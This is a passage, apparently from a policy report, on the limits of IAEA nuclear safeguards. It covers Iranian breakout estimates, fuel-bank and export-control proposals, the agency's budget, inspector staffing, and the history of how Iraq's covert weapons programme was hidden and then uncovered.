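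Published estimates put that last step at a few weeks or less. In early 2025 the Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, calculated that the plant at Fordow could produce its first 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium in less than a week. In three weeks it could produce enough for seven weapons, from a stock much smaller than Iran had by June. Iran Watch's *Iran's Nuclear Timetable* gives about a week for five weapons and less than two weeks for eight. Both estimates assume working centrifuge plants, so they do not describe Iran after the bombing.

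Suppose inspectors verify such a stock on day 1 and the state takes it away that night. After a week, the state has enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, and after three weeks, enough for several. On day 30 the inspectors return, find the storeroom empty and report it within the hour. They have met the IAEA's timeliness goal, but the state has already finished enriching the uranium.

More frequent visits and instruments that send data continuously would help. But even if an alarm went off on the first night, governments would have only about a week before the state had its first 25 kilograms. In that time the Secretariat would have to rule out an innocent explanation, the Board would have to meet and vote, and the Security Council would have to agree on a response and carry it out. Cochran argued in 2005 that the one-month goal was too short even for the IAEA's staff to write a report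 and the Board to send it to the Council, let alone for diplomatic pressure to work.

A finished weapon takes longer than breakout, though, because the uranium must still be converted to metal and built into a working device. *Steps to Weaponization* (2025), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank that favours a hard line on Iran, estimated that enrichment would take days but a crude device about six months. Jeffrey Lewis, a nonproliferation scholar, told Scientific American that there was no evidence Iran was close to a weapon. Governments might therefore have months to act.

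Those months would be much harder to observe. An enrichment plant is a known building full of machines, whereas 25 kilograms of uranium metal takes up less than a litre and a half. Once the material has left the plant, the remaining work can go on in undeclared workshops. Inspectors could say that the uranium was gone, but probably not where it was or how far the work had progressed.

The estimates also depend on what counts as a bomb. In *Iranian Breakout Timeline Now at Zero*, Albright and Burkhard (2022) argued that Iran already had enough 60 percent enriched uranium to make a nuclear explosive without enriching it further. By this measure, inspectors had no breakout left to detect. The IAEA's definitions are consistent with this, since they treat all uranium enriched to 20 percent or above as usable in a weapon without further enrichment.

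### Proposals to limit the technology

If inspectors cannot provide enough warning, another option is to lengthen the time a state would need to build a bomb. This idea predates the IAEA. In 1946 the Acheson–Lilienthal report, which advisers wrote for the US State Department, concluded that inspection alone would not be enough while nations ran their own nuclear industries. It proposed that an international authority own and operate the dangerous plants. A country with reactors but no enrichment or reprocessing plant would need years to build one before it could make a bomb, and the construction might attract attention.

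Later proposals are less sweeping. One is to remove the commercial reason for enriching at home. Since 2019 the IAEA has kept a fuel bank in Kazakhstan for countries whose normal supply fails for political reasons. It holds 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, about enough to fill one large power reactor. A fuel bank reassures a government worried about being cut off, but offers little to one that wants enrichment for prestige or as insurance against its neighbours.

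A second proposal is to put plants under multinational control, as Mohamed ElBaradei, then IAEA Director General, suggested in 2003. Britain, Germany and the Netherlands have jointly run the enrichment company Urenco since the early 1970s. If several countries own and staff a plant, one of them cannot easily divert material without the others noticing. But the host could still seize the plant, and sharing it can spread the knowledge of how to build another. A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from a Dutch contractor of Urenco in the 1970s and used them to build Pakistan's enrichment programme.

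Exporters can also refuse to sell. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974 with plutonium from a reactor that Canada supplied, the main exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate their rules. In 2004 President George W. Bush asked its members to deny enrichment and reprocessing technology to any state that did not already have full-scale working plants. In 2011 the group adopted a list of conditions instead of the ban Bush wanted. Export controls slow a programme and make it more expensive, but they do little against a state that can make its own centrifuges or buy them on the black market.

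The main objection to such restrictions is that they divide states into haves and have-nots for a second time. The NPT already lets five countries keep nuclear weapons. Under Bush's rule, countries that had built fuel plants early would have kept them, and the rest would have had to buy fuel from them indefinitely. Many developing countries regard that as a breach of the promise in Article IV, and as commercially convenient for the sellers. The 9.9 tonnes of plutonium held in Japan make the complaint harder to answer, because if one country that has kept the rules may have that much, it is difficult to tell another that it may have none.

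Defenders of limits on enrichment and reprocessing can reply that the risk varies by country and that countries can accept limits voluntarily. The United Arab Emirates gave up both activities in its 2009 nuclear agreement with the United States, and then built four power reactors. But it secured a right to reopen the terms if the United States gave a neighbour a better deal. The consistent solution would be to place every country's enrichment and reprocessing plants under international control. However, the nuclear powers have shown no interest in giving theirs up.

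### Whether latency leads to weapons

The amount of resentment worth risking depends on how often states that could build a bomb go on to do so. All the states that have nuclear weapons first learned to enrich uranium or separate plutonium. Many others learned to do this without building weapons, including Germany, the Netherlands, Brazil and Japan, which all enrich uranium.

Such a count cannot show whether the technology leads governments to want a bomb, because some already want one when they acquire it. Statistical studies have tried to separate the two explanations, with mixed results. *Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig 2009) found that states that had received sensitive help, such as enrichment or reprocessing technology, were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons. *Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009) found that even ordinary civilian nuclear cooperation made a weapons programme more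 likely, especially in countries that faced military threats.

Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, found that states with nuclear energy programmes had not been significantly more likely to seek or acquire weapons than states without them. Miller argues that a civilian programme adds technical ability but also brings political restraints, because the scrutiny it attracts makes a weapons effort easier to discover and the state has more to lose from sanctions by foreign suppliers.

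Miller studied nuclear energy in general, while Kroenig studied help with its most sensitive parts, so their findings conflict less than they seem to. Suppliers can pressure a country that imports its reactors and fuel, but a country that enriches its own uranium can get by without them for longer. Miller's second restraint is therefore probably weakest in the states with the shortest breakout times.

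## Money, inspectors and workload

The IAEA's safeguards budget for 2026 is €171.4 million, which must cover about 190 states. Safeguards account for 39 percent of the agency's operating budget, according to the IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025). Administration accounts for 22 percent, and the rest goes to nuclear safety and security, nuclear power, medical and farming uses of nuclear technology, and help for developing countries. With another €6 million for major investments, the regular budget comes to €442.1 million, nearly all of which members must pay.

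Governments also give money voluntarily. These gifts made up about €246 million, or 34.7 percent, of the agency's 2025 revenue of €708.2 million, according to the Group of 77 (2026), which speaks for developing countries. Safeguards rely on them less than some other programmes do. For 2026 the agency listed €51.3 million of safeguards work that it could do only if donors paid. In nuclear security, which includes protecting material from thieves, it needed donors for €43 million of a €50.3 million programme.

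The regular safeguards budget for 2026 breaks down as follows:

| Purpose | € million |
|---|---|
| Three divisions that carry out inspections | 68.6 |
| Cameras, seals and other instruments | 25.0 |
| Computer systems | 18.2 |
| Management and shared services | 18.0 |
| Analysis of declarations, satellite images and open sources | 14.4 |
| Laboratory analysis of samples | 12.6 |
| Planning, methods and training | 9.5 |
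| Other verification tasks | 3.2 |
| Special projects | 1.9 |
| Total | 171.4 |

The agency carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications in 191 states in 2025, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). The IAEA counted more than 3,000 for 2024, at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations. Inspectors spent over 14,000 days in the field in 2023, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International.

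The safeguards budget was €171.4 million in 2025, or about €57,000 for each verification in the field. It works out to roughly €130,000 a year for each of the 1,300 places under safeguards, including the cost of laboratories and head office. In 2023, each place received an average of about 11 days of inspection. Individual places differ widely from these averages, since a university laboratory with a few grams of uranium needs far less attention than a plant that separates plutonium.

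### More work on a frozen budget

In The Korea Times' *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources*, Carlson and John Tilemann, a former chief of staff to two IAEA Directors General, describe how the budget became so tight. In the 1980s the main Western contributors, who consulted one another as the "Geneva Group", began to impose "zero real growth" on UN organizations, so that budgets rose only with prices. They later moved to "zero nominal growth", which kept budgets at the same sum every year regardless of prices.

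Meanwhile, the inspectors' workload grew. Few states had an Additional Protocol in force in 2000. By 30 June 2025, 144 did, according to the IAEA, and each protocol adds to the inspectors' work. Twenty countries joined the agency in the decade before the 2026–2027 budget, bringing membership to 180. Massimo Aparo, head of the safeguards department, said of the 2024 results that the amount of nuclear material and the number of facilities under safeguards were still rising.

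For 2026 and 2027 the Secretariat asked for zero real growth, assuming its costs would rise 3.8 percent a year. Members froze the budget instead. The agency, which had found €4.4 million in efficiencies, has about €17 million less than it asked for in 2026 and €34 million less in 2027, or €51 million over the two years. Salaries and benefits are 74 percent of the operating budget, so there is little else to cut.

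In May 2026 the EU (2026) told the Board's committee that successive budget freezes were "real cuts" and that safeguards would probably need more money. It then supported the freeze for the sake of consensus.

The IAEA's workload will probably keep growing. Grossi told the General Conference in September 2026 that the world's nuclear power capacity could more than triple by 2060, according to Global Issues' *IAEA chief underscores commitment to nuclear safety and verification* (2026). The agency is also preparing to inspect a plant in Japan that will make reactor fuel containing plutonium, and underground stores for spent fuel in Finland and Sweden. None of the three countries is suspected of wanting a bomb. Because inspection effort depends largely on how much nuclear material a state has, the agency would spend much of any new money on inspecting countries that cooperate.

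### How members share the bill

The IAEA sets its members' contributions by adjusting the scale the UN uses for its own budget, according to the agency's *Scale of Assessment of Member States' Contributions towards the Regular Budget* (2025). The United States, the largest contributor, pays 22 percent of the UN's budget but has a base rate of 25 percent at the IAEA, so most other members pay about 96 percent of their UN share.

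The agency calculates members' safeguards contributions separately. For 2026, 122 members, most of them developing countries, belong to a scheme that once gave them all partial relief from safeguards costs. The agency has phased out the relief for some, and the last group now pays 88 percent of its normal rate. A country in that group with a UN share of 0.1 percent would owe about €146,000 for safeguards instead of €166,000, plus €256,000 for everything else. Thirty-two members, mostly rich ones, cover the difference.

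Both the Board and the General Conference must approve the total budget by a two-thirds majority. If all 35 Board members vote, 12 can block a budget, whereas it takes 18 to block a finding of noncompliance. The two-thirds rule gives the large contributors and the developing countries leverage over each other. The Group of 77 wants the budget to reflect the "equal importance" of safeguards, safety and the promotion of peaceful uses. A government that wants more inspections may therefore have to pay for more technical assistance as well.

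### Late payment

Members' contributions are due on 1 January or 30 days after the Director General requests them, whichever is later. In May 2026 members still owed €124.2 million, nearly a third of the 2025 assessment. The EU (2026) called the increase "unprecedented". The following month Grossi warned that the agency would be unable to meet its legal obligations unless it received significant payments soon. Carlson and Tilemann blame mainly the United States and China, which are together responsible for 45 percent of the budget and have increasingly paid late.

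The agency has only a small reserve for such delays. The Secretariat has proposed enlarging it to one-twelfth of the regular budget, about €37 million, which would cover one month's spending. The amount outstanding in May was more than three months' spending.

The Statute's penalty for arrears does little to make members pay on time. A member loses its vote only when it owes two years' contributions, so the United States could hold back nearly half of one year's budget and still vote on the Board. Carlson and Tilemann call the current delays "bullying behaviour" and fear that they could give the two countries undue influence over the agency's work. They raise a similar concern about voluntary gifts, because donors can choose what to support. They give no example of money changing a safeguards conclusion, but the agency does depend on funding from governments that it must judge.

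Late payment had little effect on the agency's overall level of activity, at least in 2025, when it spent 99.8 percent of its regular budget, slightly more than in 2024. If money runs short, however, the agency will have to postpone or cancel work, and a missed inspection can leave a gap in the record that a later one cannot fill.

### Inspectors and the right to refuse them

Carlson and Tilemann put the number of inspectors at about 800. If they had shared the 14,000 days in the field equally, each would have spent less than 18 days a year on site. The 800 therefore probably include many people who work mainly in Vienna, such as analysts and technicians.

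Article VII.C of the IAEA's Statute requires the agency's permanent staff to "be kept to a minimum". The agency employs most of its professional staff on fixed-term contracts, normally for no more than seven years in all. This brings in people with recent experience of the nuclear industry and lets more countries have nationals on the staff. But an inspector may need years to learn how a particular enrichment plant works, and may then have to leave. The agency lists keeping "critical institutional knowledge" among its main challenges for 2026 and 2027.

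States can also remove experienced inspectors. Under the IAEA's model agreement, a government may object to an inspector even after accepting the appointment, and the agency must then propose someone else. The Additional Protocol speeds up appointments by treating an inspector as accepted unless the state objects within three months, but states keep the right to object.

A government may have legitimate reasons to reject an inspector, such as fear that the inspector is a spy or will pass industrial secrets to a competitor. But a state can also use this right to weaken inspections, as Iran did in September 2023 when it withdrew its acceptance of several inspectors. According to Grossi, they made up about a third of the agency's most experienced core group for Iran. He condemned the decision but acknowledged that the safeguards agreement formally permitted it. A larger budget would have given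 the agency more people to propose as replacements, but Iran could have refused them too.

### What the money buys

Laboratory work is one of the agency's best ways to find activity that a state has not declared. Inspectors wipe surfaces in a plant with cotton cloths, and laboratories measure the isotopes in the microscopic particles that stick to the cloths. If a state has declared that a plant enriches uranium to 5 percent and the cloths pick up particles enriched to 20 percent, the state has to explain them. Removing every such particle from a building is very difficult.

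The agency collected nearly 1,000 samples in 2025, Xinhua reported. In 2022 it acquired another large mass spectrometer, which measures individual particles, and it shares the analysis with a network of laboratories in member states. It expects demand for this analysis to keep rising and will need more help from the network.

Satellite images cover places that inspectors cannot enter. The agency acquired more than 2,800 of them from commercial suppliers in 2025. They can show a new building, a tunnel entrance or trucks at a bombed site, but not what is happening under a roof. Inspectors use them mainly to decide where to request access.

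At declared sites in 2025, the agency had nearly 1,400 cameras and checked more than 24,000 seals. Some instruments send their data to Vienna, so analysts can notice a problem without waiting for the next visit. This is the most direct way money can shorten the delay between a diversion and its discovery. Software helps the agency handle the volume of material. The IAEA's *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification* summarizes a January 2025 workshop where participants reported that AI was already useful for reviewing surveillance footage and sorting open-source information, but wanted people to keep control of the agency's conclusions.

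The cameras and data links depend on the state's consent, since a government can switch them off.

### The cost of inspecting Iran

Iran is the only country with its own inspection project in the safeguards budget. The agency also has an Office for Verification in Iran, which is part of one of its three inspection divisions. That division had a budget of €29.1 million in 2025, while the other two had a little under €20 million each.

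The €29.1 million was 17 percent of the safeguards budget, and Iran accounted for only part of it because the division also inspects other countries. However, inspecting Iran also used some of the separate budgets for laboratories and instruments. The IAEA estimated that monitoring under the 2015 nuclear deal and the Additional Protocol cost €9.2 million a year on top of ordinary inspections in Iran, equivalent to about 5 percent of the 2025 safeguards budget. Iran ended much of this extra monitoring in 2021.

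This was a large share for one of about 190 countries, but a small sum for the information it bought. In June 2025 the agency could still estimate Iran's stock of 60 percent enriched uranium to a tenth of a kilogram. The division's budget is slightly higher for 2026 than for 2025, although Iran told the agency in February 2026 that normal safeguards were "legally untenable" (IAEA, 2026), and inspectors stopped verification there after 28 February (Institute for Science and International Security, 2026).

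### Whether more money would have changed the outcomes

More money would mostly have helped with detection, and only where inspectors had the right to look. Before 1991, inspectors in Iraq could visit only places agreed beforehand, so doubling the budget would have paid for more visits to those places. It could not have provided the much wider access that the Security Council gave a special IAEA team after the Gulf War.

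Since then the agency has gained access to more places and better tools for choosing which to visit, so a shortage of money now hampers its work more. More analysts and satellite images might help it find a hidden workshop sooner. With more instruments that transmit data, it could learn within hours that a state had moved enriched uranium, though governments would still have little time to respond.

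Money has much less to do with the failures to act. When North Korea refused a special inspection in 1993, the agency already knew which sites it wanted to see. In June 2025 the Board had enough evidence to find Iran in noncompliance but put off reporting Iran to the Security Council. Stronger evidence might have won over some members that abstained, but probably not Russia.

A larger budget would be most useful if a country that had shut inspectors out let them back in. The agency already pays to stay ready to return to North Korea, which expelled its inspectors in 2009. In Iran, it would have to find and measure uranium that may lie under collapsed tunnels, then check years of incomplete records. It might have to start at short notice, before its largest contributors had paid for the year.

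Governments could afford a larger safeguards budget. Doubling it would cost the United States about €43 million a year at its base rate.

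## Iraq before 1991: a weapons programme beside inspected sites

Iraq had belonged to the NPT since 1969, and all its declared nuclear material was under IAEA safeguards. Inspectors visited the Tuwaitha Nuclear Research Centre, south of Baghdad, twice a year to check that material. During the 1980s, Iraqi scientists at the same site were learning to enrich uranium for a bomb. The agency found out only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War.

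### Inside Tuwaitha

Inspectors had access to four places at Tuwaitha: two research reactors, a fuel store and a small laboratory that made fuel. These took up little more than a quarter of the site, according to *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992), an account by a former senior member of the safeguards department. In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, an oral history from PNNL, an American government laboratory, a former inspector recalls hundreds of buildings behind an earth bank more than 30 metres high. Iraq had built the bank to defend against air attack, but it also kept outsiders from seeing in.

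In the other buildings, engineers worked mainly on electromagnetic separation. In this method, a machine fires a beam of charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field, where the lighter uranium-235 curves more tightly than uranium-238 and lands in a separate collector. The United States had enriched uranium for the Hiroshima bomb this way, then abandoned the method and declassified much of it. Albright (1997) explains in *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons* that Iraq could make the main equipment itself and that export controls did not cover it. The process uses a lot of electricity, which Iraq had in surplus.

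Once the prototypes worked, Iraq began building a full-scale plant at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, and a copy of it at Ash Sharqat. A separate group at Rashdiya, on the edge of Baghdad, worked on centrifuges with secret drawings and parts from German engineers. In their article *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, Davis and Kay, who were members of the 1991 inspection teams, put the workforce at about 7,000 scientists and 20,000 other workers.

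Iraq also cheated inside the buildings that inspectors visited. Its scientists secretly made fuel, irradiated it in the Soviet-supplied reactor and separated about 3 grams of plutonium from it. They got another 3 grams from fuel that the IAEA had agreed to exempt from safeguards. The total was less than a thousandth of a significant quantity, but the scientists learned the chemistry by producing it. Inspections usually fell in April and November, so the staff knew when inspectors would be away.

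### Why inspectors missed it

Routine inspections covered only declared material, and nobody was assigned to look for a hidden programme. Baute (2004), who headed the IAEA's Iraq office when writing *Timeline Iraq*, recalls a general belief that states which had joined the NPT would honour it.

The agency had the right to request a special inspection but had never used it. According to Davis and Kay, no NPT member had asked for one in Iraq or supplied information that would justify one. The IAEA's directors also had a policy of not working with intelligence agencies, and would probably have refused such information.

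Iraq's centrifuge work left clues because Iraq had to buy from abroad for it. Baute says in the PNNL interviews that published sources in the late 1980s already pointed to Iraq's interest in centrifuges, and that some governments knew more. Electromagnetic separation left far fewer clues. Davis and Kay count it as a major error that intelligence agencies, the IAEA and independent experts all failed to expect anyone to revive this method from the 1940s. Sharing intelligence might therefore have exposed the centrifuges without revealing the larger electromagnetic effort.

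Dillon and Baute, in *An Overview of the IAEA Action Team Activities in Iraq*, concede that Iraq was a serious failure of safeguards, but blame the system rather than the staff who ran it. They led the agency's Iraq team, so they had some interest in that verdict. The verdict is mostly fair, because governments had written the rules and set the budget, but the agency never tested its one power to go beyond declared sites.

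### The Israeli strike on Osirak

Iraq's first likely route to a bomb was plutonium. In 1976 it bought a 40-megawatt research reactor from France, known as Osirak, which would have operated under safeguards at Tuwaitha. Israel bombed it in June 1981, shortly before it was due to start. Iraqi scientists had estimated in 1979 that the reactor could make at most 2 kilograms of plutonium a year. According to Albright, unofficial French estimates were about twice as high and Israeli estimates about four times as high. Iraq could have had a significant quantity every year by the Israeli estimate, or every four years by the Iraqi one.

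Historians and officials still disagree about whether the attack slowed Iraq's nuclear effort or spurred it. Jaffar Dhia Jaffar, the physicist who ran the enrichment programme, told inspectors that it could not have gone ahead without the bombing. Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, used new Iraqi sources to conclude that the attack triggered a covert weapons programme where none had existed, but forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical path. President Saddam Hussein committed to a tenfold increase in scientists and money at Tuwaitha, according to the Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux*.

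However, Iraqi scientists were already studying enrichment before 1981, and Albright reports a common view among specialists that Iraq meant to use its foreign-built facilities, or secret copies of them, to make plutonium for weapons. Jaffar also had an obvious reason to blame Israel. Davis and Kay thought Iraq's real intentions for the reactor were still unknown.

The bombing stopped Iraq from using the Osirak reactor, and ten years later Iraq still had made no bomb material of its own. But it also moved the weapons effort from a French-built reactor that inspectors would have visited to buildings they never entered. Nobody can now establish whether Iraq would have had a bomb sooner without the attack, because that depends on what Saddam would have done with Osirak.

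### The plan to use inspected fuel

When Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, its enrichment plants were still far from producing weapons-grade uranium. The leadership instead ordered scientists to use the highly enriched uranium in the country's research reactor fuel, which France and the Soviet Union had supplied and which was under IAEA safeguards. The scientists were to extract the uranium, enrich part of it further and build one weapon within six months.

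The IAEA later estimated that the plan could have yielded about 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, according to NTI, an American nonproliferation organization. That is close to one significant quantity. Iraq intended to wait until inspectors had made their routine check in November 1990 and to finish by April 1991, according to the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*. The next inspection would normally have taken place that April. Inspectors could have verified every fuel element in November and discovered the theft only when the bomb was ready.

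Iraq wanted fuel that was already enriched because its centrifuges could enrich uranium only slowly. By the war its engineers had one machine that performed well. It could do about 2 separative work units (the standard measure of enrichment effort) a year. Making a kilogram of weapons-usable uranium from natural uranium takes about 200, so that machine would have needed a century. The 50 machines that Iraq planned to use would have made half a kilogram a year from natural uranium, but far more from the reactor fuel.

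Allied bombing halted all this work in January 1991. Later estimates of how close Iraq had come vary with the route:

| Route | Position in January 1991 | Estimated time to a bomb or its material |
|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic separation at Tarmiya | 8 of 70 first-stage machines running, well below their design output | Enough material in 18 to 30 months (Davis and Kay), or not before 1992–1993 and probably a year or two later (Albright) |
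| Centrifuges | One successful machine | A few years from a working plant (Albright) |
| Reactor fuel | Several months behind schedule | A device by the summer or end of 1991 (Albright) |

The estimate for reactor fuel assumes Iraq would have solved its remaining technical problems. The device would also have been about 120 centimetres across, too wide for Iraq's Al Hussein missile. A smaller warhead would have taken much longer. Davis and Kay wrote in 1992, before Iraq admitted to the reactor-fuel plan, so their figure covers only uranium that Iraq would have enriched from scratch.

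### How the programme came to light

Security Council resolution 687, which set the ceasefire terms in April 1991, required Iraq to declare everything related to nuclear weapons and to let the IAEA inspect it. Iraq first replied that it had nothing to declare. Nine days later it listed some nuclear materials and facilities, but none of the plants it had built for the weapons programme.

The first inspection team arrived in mid-May and found the reactor fuel, some of which Iraqi staff had buried in pits on farmland during the bombing. At Tuwaitha, someone had stripped the wrecked buildings and spread rubble from elsewhere to cover traces of the work. The team also visited Tarmiya, which Iraq described as an electrical transformer factory, but the site had a far larger power supply than such a factory would need.

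Inspectors brought photographs of Tarmiya back to Vienna. A veteran of the American wartime programme sorted them into two piles, one for each stage of enrichment, and said the layout was typical of the plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Around the same time, an Iraqi defector who claimed to have been an electrical engineer on a huge electromagnetic separation project helped to explain the buildings. Reconnaissance pictures showed Iraqis near Tuwaitha digging up large metal discs, which turned out to be parts of the separation magnets.

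The second team tried to find the discs. On 23 June guards refused it entry to a military site at Abu Ghraib, and when it got in three days later the equipment was gone. On 28 June it arrived without warning at another base, near Falluja. Guards again kept the team out but let some members climb a water tower, and from there they saw about 100 trucks leaving by the back. Inspectors drove around the base, caught up with the convoy and photographed the equipment while Iraqi security men shot at the inspectors.

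On 7 July Iraq admitted to a large enrichment programme. According to Thorne, it also disclosed nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported to the IAEA. It still denied any work on weapons, but in September inspectors acting on intelligence found documents in central Baghdad that proved otherwise. Iraq did not reveal the plan to use reactor fuel until August 1995, after Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who had overseen the programme, left the country.

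### The Board's first noncompliance finding

The Board found Iraq in noncompliance on 18 July 1991, eleven days after the admission, and reported the finding to the Security Council and the UN General Assembly. The finding, recorded in the IAEA's *Iraq's Non-Compliance with Its Safeguards Obligations* (1991), was the agency's first. In August the Director General sent the Board a further report on the plutonium Iraq had separated in safeguarded buildings.

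Iraq's foreign minister denied the charge, saying that the programme did "not entail any departure from, or violation of" the NPT or the safeguards agreement, according to *UK Iraq strategy 1990 to 2000*, a chapter of Britain's Iraq Inquiry. Although enrichment was legal, Iraq broke the law by hiding hundreds of tonnes of uranium from inspectors.

This was an unusually easy case for the Board. Inspectors had photographs and a confession, and according to an IAEA document, all five permanent members of the Security Council sponsored the draft resolution. Iraq had just lost a war and was already under UN sanctions and a Chapter VII inspection order, so the Board did not have to persuade the Council to act. The finding also relied on evidence from inspections the Council had ordered, because ordinary safeguards had produced none.

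### Changes the agency could make at once

The IAEA began to change its methods before governments had agreed on a new treaty text. In 1992 the Board told states to submit design information as soon as they decided to build a nuclear facility, instead of by the usual deadline of 180 days before nuclear material arrived. Under the old deadline, Iraq could have argued that it did not yet have to declare Ash Sharqat, which still had no separation equipment in January 1991.

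Environmental sampling came directly from the inspectors' work in Iraq. At Tarmiya, cloth swipes picked up traces of nuclear material that were inconsistent with the claim that the site was only an electrical factory. Inspectors then adopted the technique for ordinary safeguards and used it in North Korea the following year.

The agency also began to accept intelligence from member states. Such intelligence had led inspectors to the trucks and the documents, but Baute warns that human sources can embellish or invent stories, which inspectors cannot check without access to the place. The agency also depends on what governments choose to share, and those governments may want a particular answer.

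In December 1993 the Board endorsed a wider reform effort. It was called Programme 93+2 because the Secretariat planned to finish it within two years, before the 1995 NPT conference. The Secretariat sorted its proposals into those it could carry out under existing agreements and those that needed new legal authority. The second group took longer to negotiate and became the Additional Protocol, whose model text the Board approved in May 1997.

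### What the Additional Protocol adds

A state with an Additional Protocol must give the IAEA much more information about its nuclear industry. It must describe every building on its nuclear sites, including those without nuclear material, and report on uranium mines, fuel research, factories that make equipment such as centrifuges, and trade in specialized nuclear goods.

Inspectors can ask to see any place on a nuclear site with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there for an inspection. Elsewhere in the country, they can ask to take environmental samples at a location they choose. The state may limit what they see to protect commercial secrets or sensitive designs. If it cannot provide access to a location away from its declared sites, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the agency's questions another way.

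In the PNNL interviews, Baute objects when newspapers describe access under the Additional Protocol as "anytime, anywhere". The Protocol does not let inspectors search a country systematically, and they need a reason to visit most places away from known sites. The agency had rights close to "anytime, anywhere" in Iraq after 1991, but only because the Security Council imposed them on a defeated country.

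Baute argues that with these powers the agency would have prevented most of the secret work in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha. This is plausible, since Iraq would have had to describe each building and could have expected a visit. It is less clear that the powers would have prevented the work at Tarmiya and Rashdiya, which were away from the declared site, because inspectors would have needed a tip or a suspicious image to go there. The Protocol would have done little to stop the plan to seize the reactor fuel, because the fuel was already declared.

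Iraq would also have had to sign an Additional Protocol. At the end of 2024, 137 of the 188 states without nuclear weapons had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*. Another 47 had only the safeguards agreement. The IAEA's total of 144 protocols in June 2025 is higher partly because it includes nuclear-armed states, whose protocols have narrower terms.

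Several important states had no Additional Protocol at the end of 2024, including Argentina and Brazil, which have both developed enrichment, and Egypt, Saudi Arabia and Syria. Algeria had signed one in 2018 but not brought it into force, according to the IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* (2024). North Korea never had one. Iran applied its Protocol provisionally from January 2016 and stopped in February 2021, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

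A state that refuses the Protocol does not always have something to hide. Argentina and Brazil have inspected each other's nuclear sites through a joint agency since the early 1990s. Brazil objects to making a voluntary measure the standard for safeguards, according to Hiroshima for Peace, a website of Hiroshima Prefecture. South Africa, which built nuclear weapons and then dismantled them, wants every state to adopt the Protocol but agrees that it is voluntary.

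## Iraq from 1991 to 2003: inspection under Security Council orders

The UN Security Council imposed inspections on Iraq after the Gulf War, whereas the Additional Protocol is voluntary. *Resolution 687 (1991)*, which set the ceasefire terms, required Iraq to give up any nuclear weapons, all material usable in them, and every related component, laboratory and factory. The IAEA would take away the material and destroy, remove or disable everything else.

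The Council also kept most of the trade embargo it had imposed after Iraq invaded Kuwait. Food and medicine were exempt, but other countries could not buy Iraqi oil until the Council agreed that Iraq had disarmed.

A new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), dealt with Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its missiles. It also chose which undeclared sites the nuclear inspectors would visit. David Kay, who led some of the 1991 inspections, told James Sutterlin in *Interview with David Kay* (2000) that the first draft of the resolution gave the IAEA no role, and that France insisted on one. The Council then gave the work to the Director General instead of the Board because Iraq often had a seat on the Board.

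Iraq obstructed the first inspection teams, and the UN Security Council responded with stricter terms. *Resolution 707 (1991)*, passed unanimously in August, demanded unrestricted access to any place, record or vehicle that inspectors wanted to see, and ordered Iraq to stop all nuclear work except the use of isotopes in medicine, farming and industry. *Resolution 715 (1991)*, passed in October, approved plans for long-term monitoring.

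| | Ordinary safeguards | Iraq after 1991 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Agreement with the state | Security Council orders under Chapter VII |
| Where inspectors may go | Places agreed beforehand | Anywhere |
| Notice | Usually a day to a week | None |
| Enrichment and reprocessing | Legal if the state declares the material | Forbidden |
| Weapons-related equipment | Inspectors can only report it | Inspectors destroy or remove it |
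| If the state refuses | The Board may report it to the Security Council | The oil embargo continues, and Council members may threaten force |

The ban on enrichment made the inspectors' job simpler, because any centrifuge in Iraq was a violation.

The agency took time to get used to its new powers. At first Hans Blix, the Director General, wanted inspectors to tell Iraq a day or two ahead where they were going. Kay broke with that practice in June 1991 by arriving unannounced at the base near Falluja. Some of the agency's safeguards inspectors complained that this had put them in danger, because other countries would now expect surprise visits from them too.

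### Four days in a car park

On 23 September 1991, Iraqi officials seized a large collection of documents from a team that Kay was leading in Baghdad and returned them about six hours later. Iraq later said it had used the time to list the papers and remove those on weapons work, according to *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*, a 1998 digest of IAEA reports by the Federation of American Scientists.

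The inspectors refused to hand over a second set of documents, so Iraq would not let them leave the site with it. The Stars and Stripes (1991), an American military newspaper, reported that the team had 44 people. They spent four days in the car park, and Kay gave CNN a telephone interview from there. Iraq's deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz, said the documents were "for CIA purposes", the Los Angeles Times (1991) reported. Iraq let the team leave with the documents after the president of the Security Council threatened enforcement action, according to a chronology in the United Nations' *UNSCOM*.

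The documents proved that Iraq had built a complex at Al Atheer to develop and produce nuclear weapons. Allied aircraft had left its main building standing during the war because Iraq had made the site look unfinished. Kay told Sutterlin that they had bombed the cafeteria instead. Inspectors later had the complex blown up. Kay concluded that air forces depend on intelligence as much as inspectors do, because they can't destroy a site that nobody has identified.

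Aziz's accusation had some basis. American and British intelligence officers briefed the teams in Bahrain before they went into Iraq, and Kay reported back to the officers afterwards. Kay said UNSCOM's head had ordered this and that it made the next set of leads more accurate. Without such leads the inspectors would have found much less, but the arrangement made it easy for Iraq to call them spies.

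### Destroying the programme

The Council had given the IAEA 45 days to draw up a plan for eliminating Iraq's nuclear programme and another 45 to carry it out, but the work took until early 1994. Inspectors used explosives to destroy buildings with more than 50,000 square metres of floor space. They destroyed or disabled over 1,900 pieces of equipment and 600 tons of special alloys, according to FAS.

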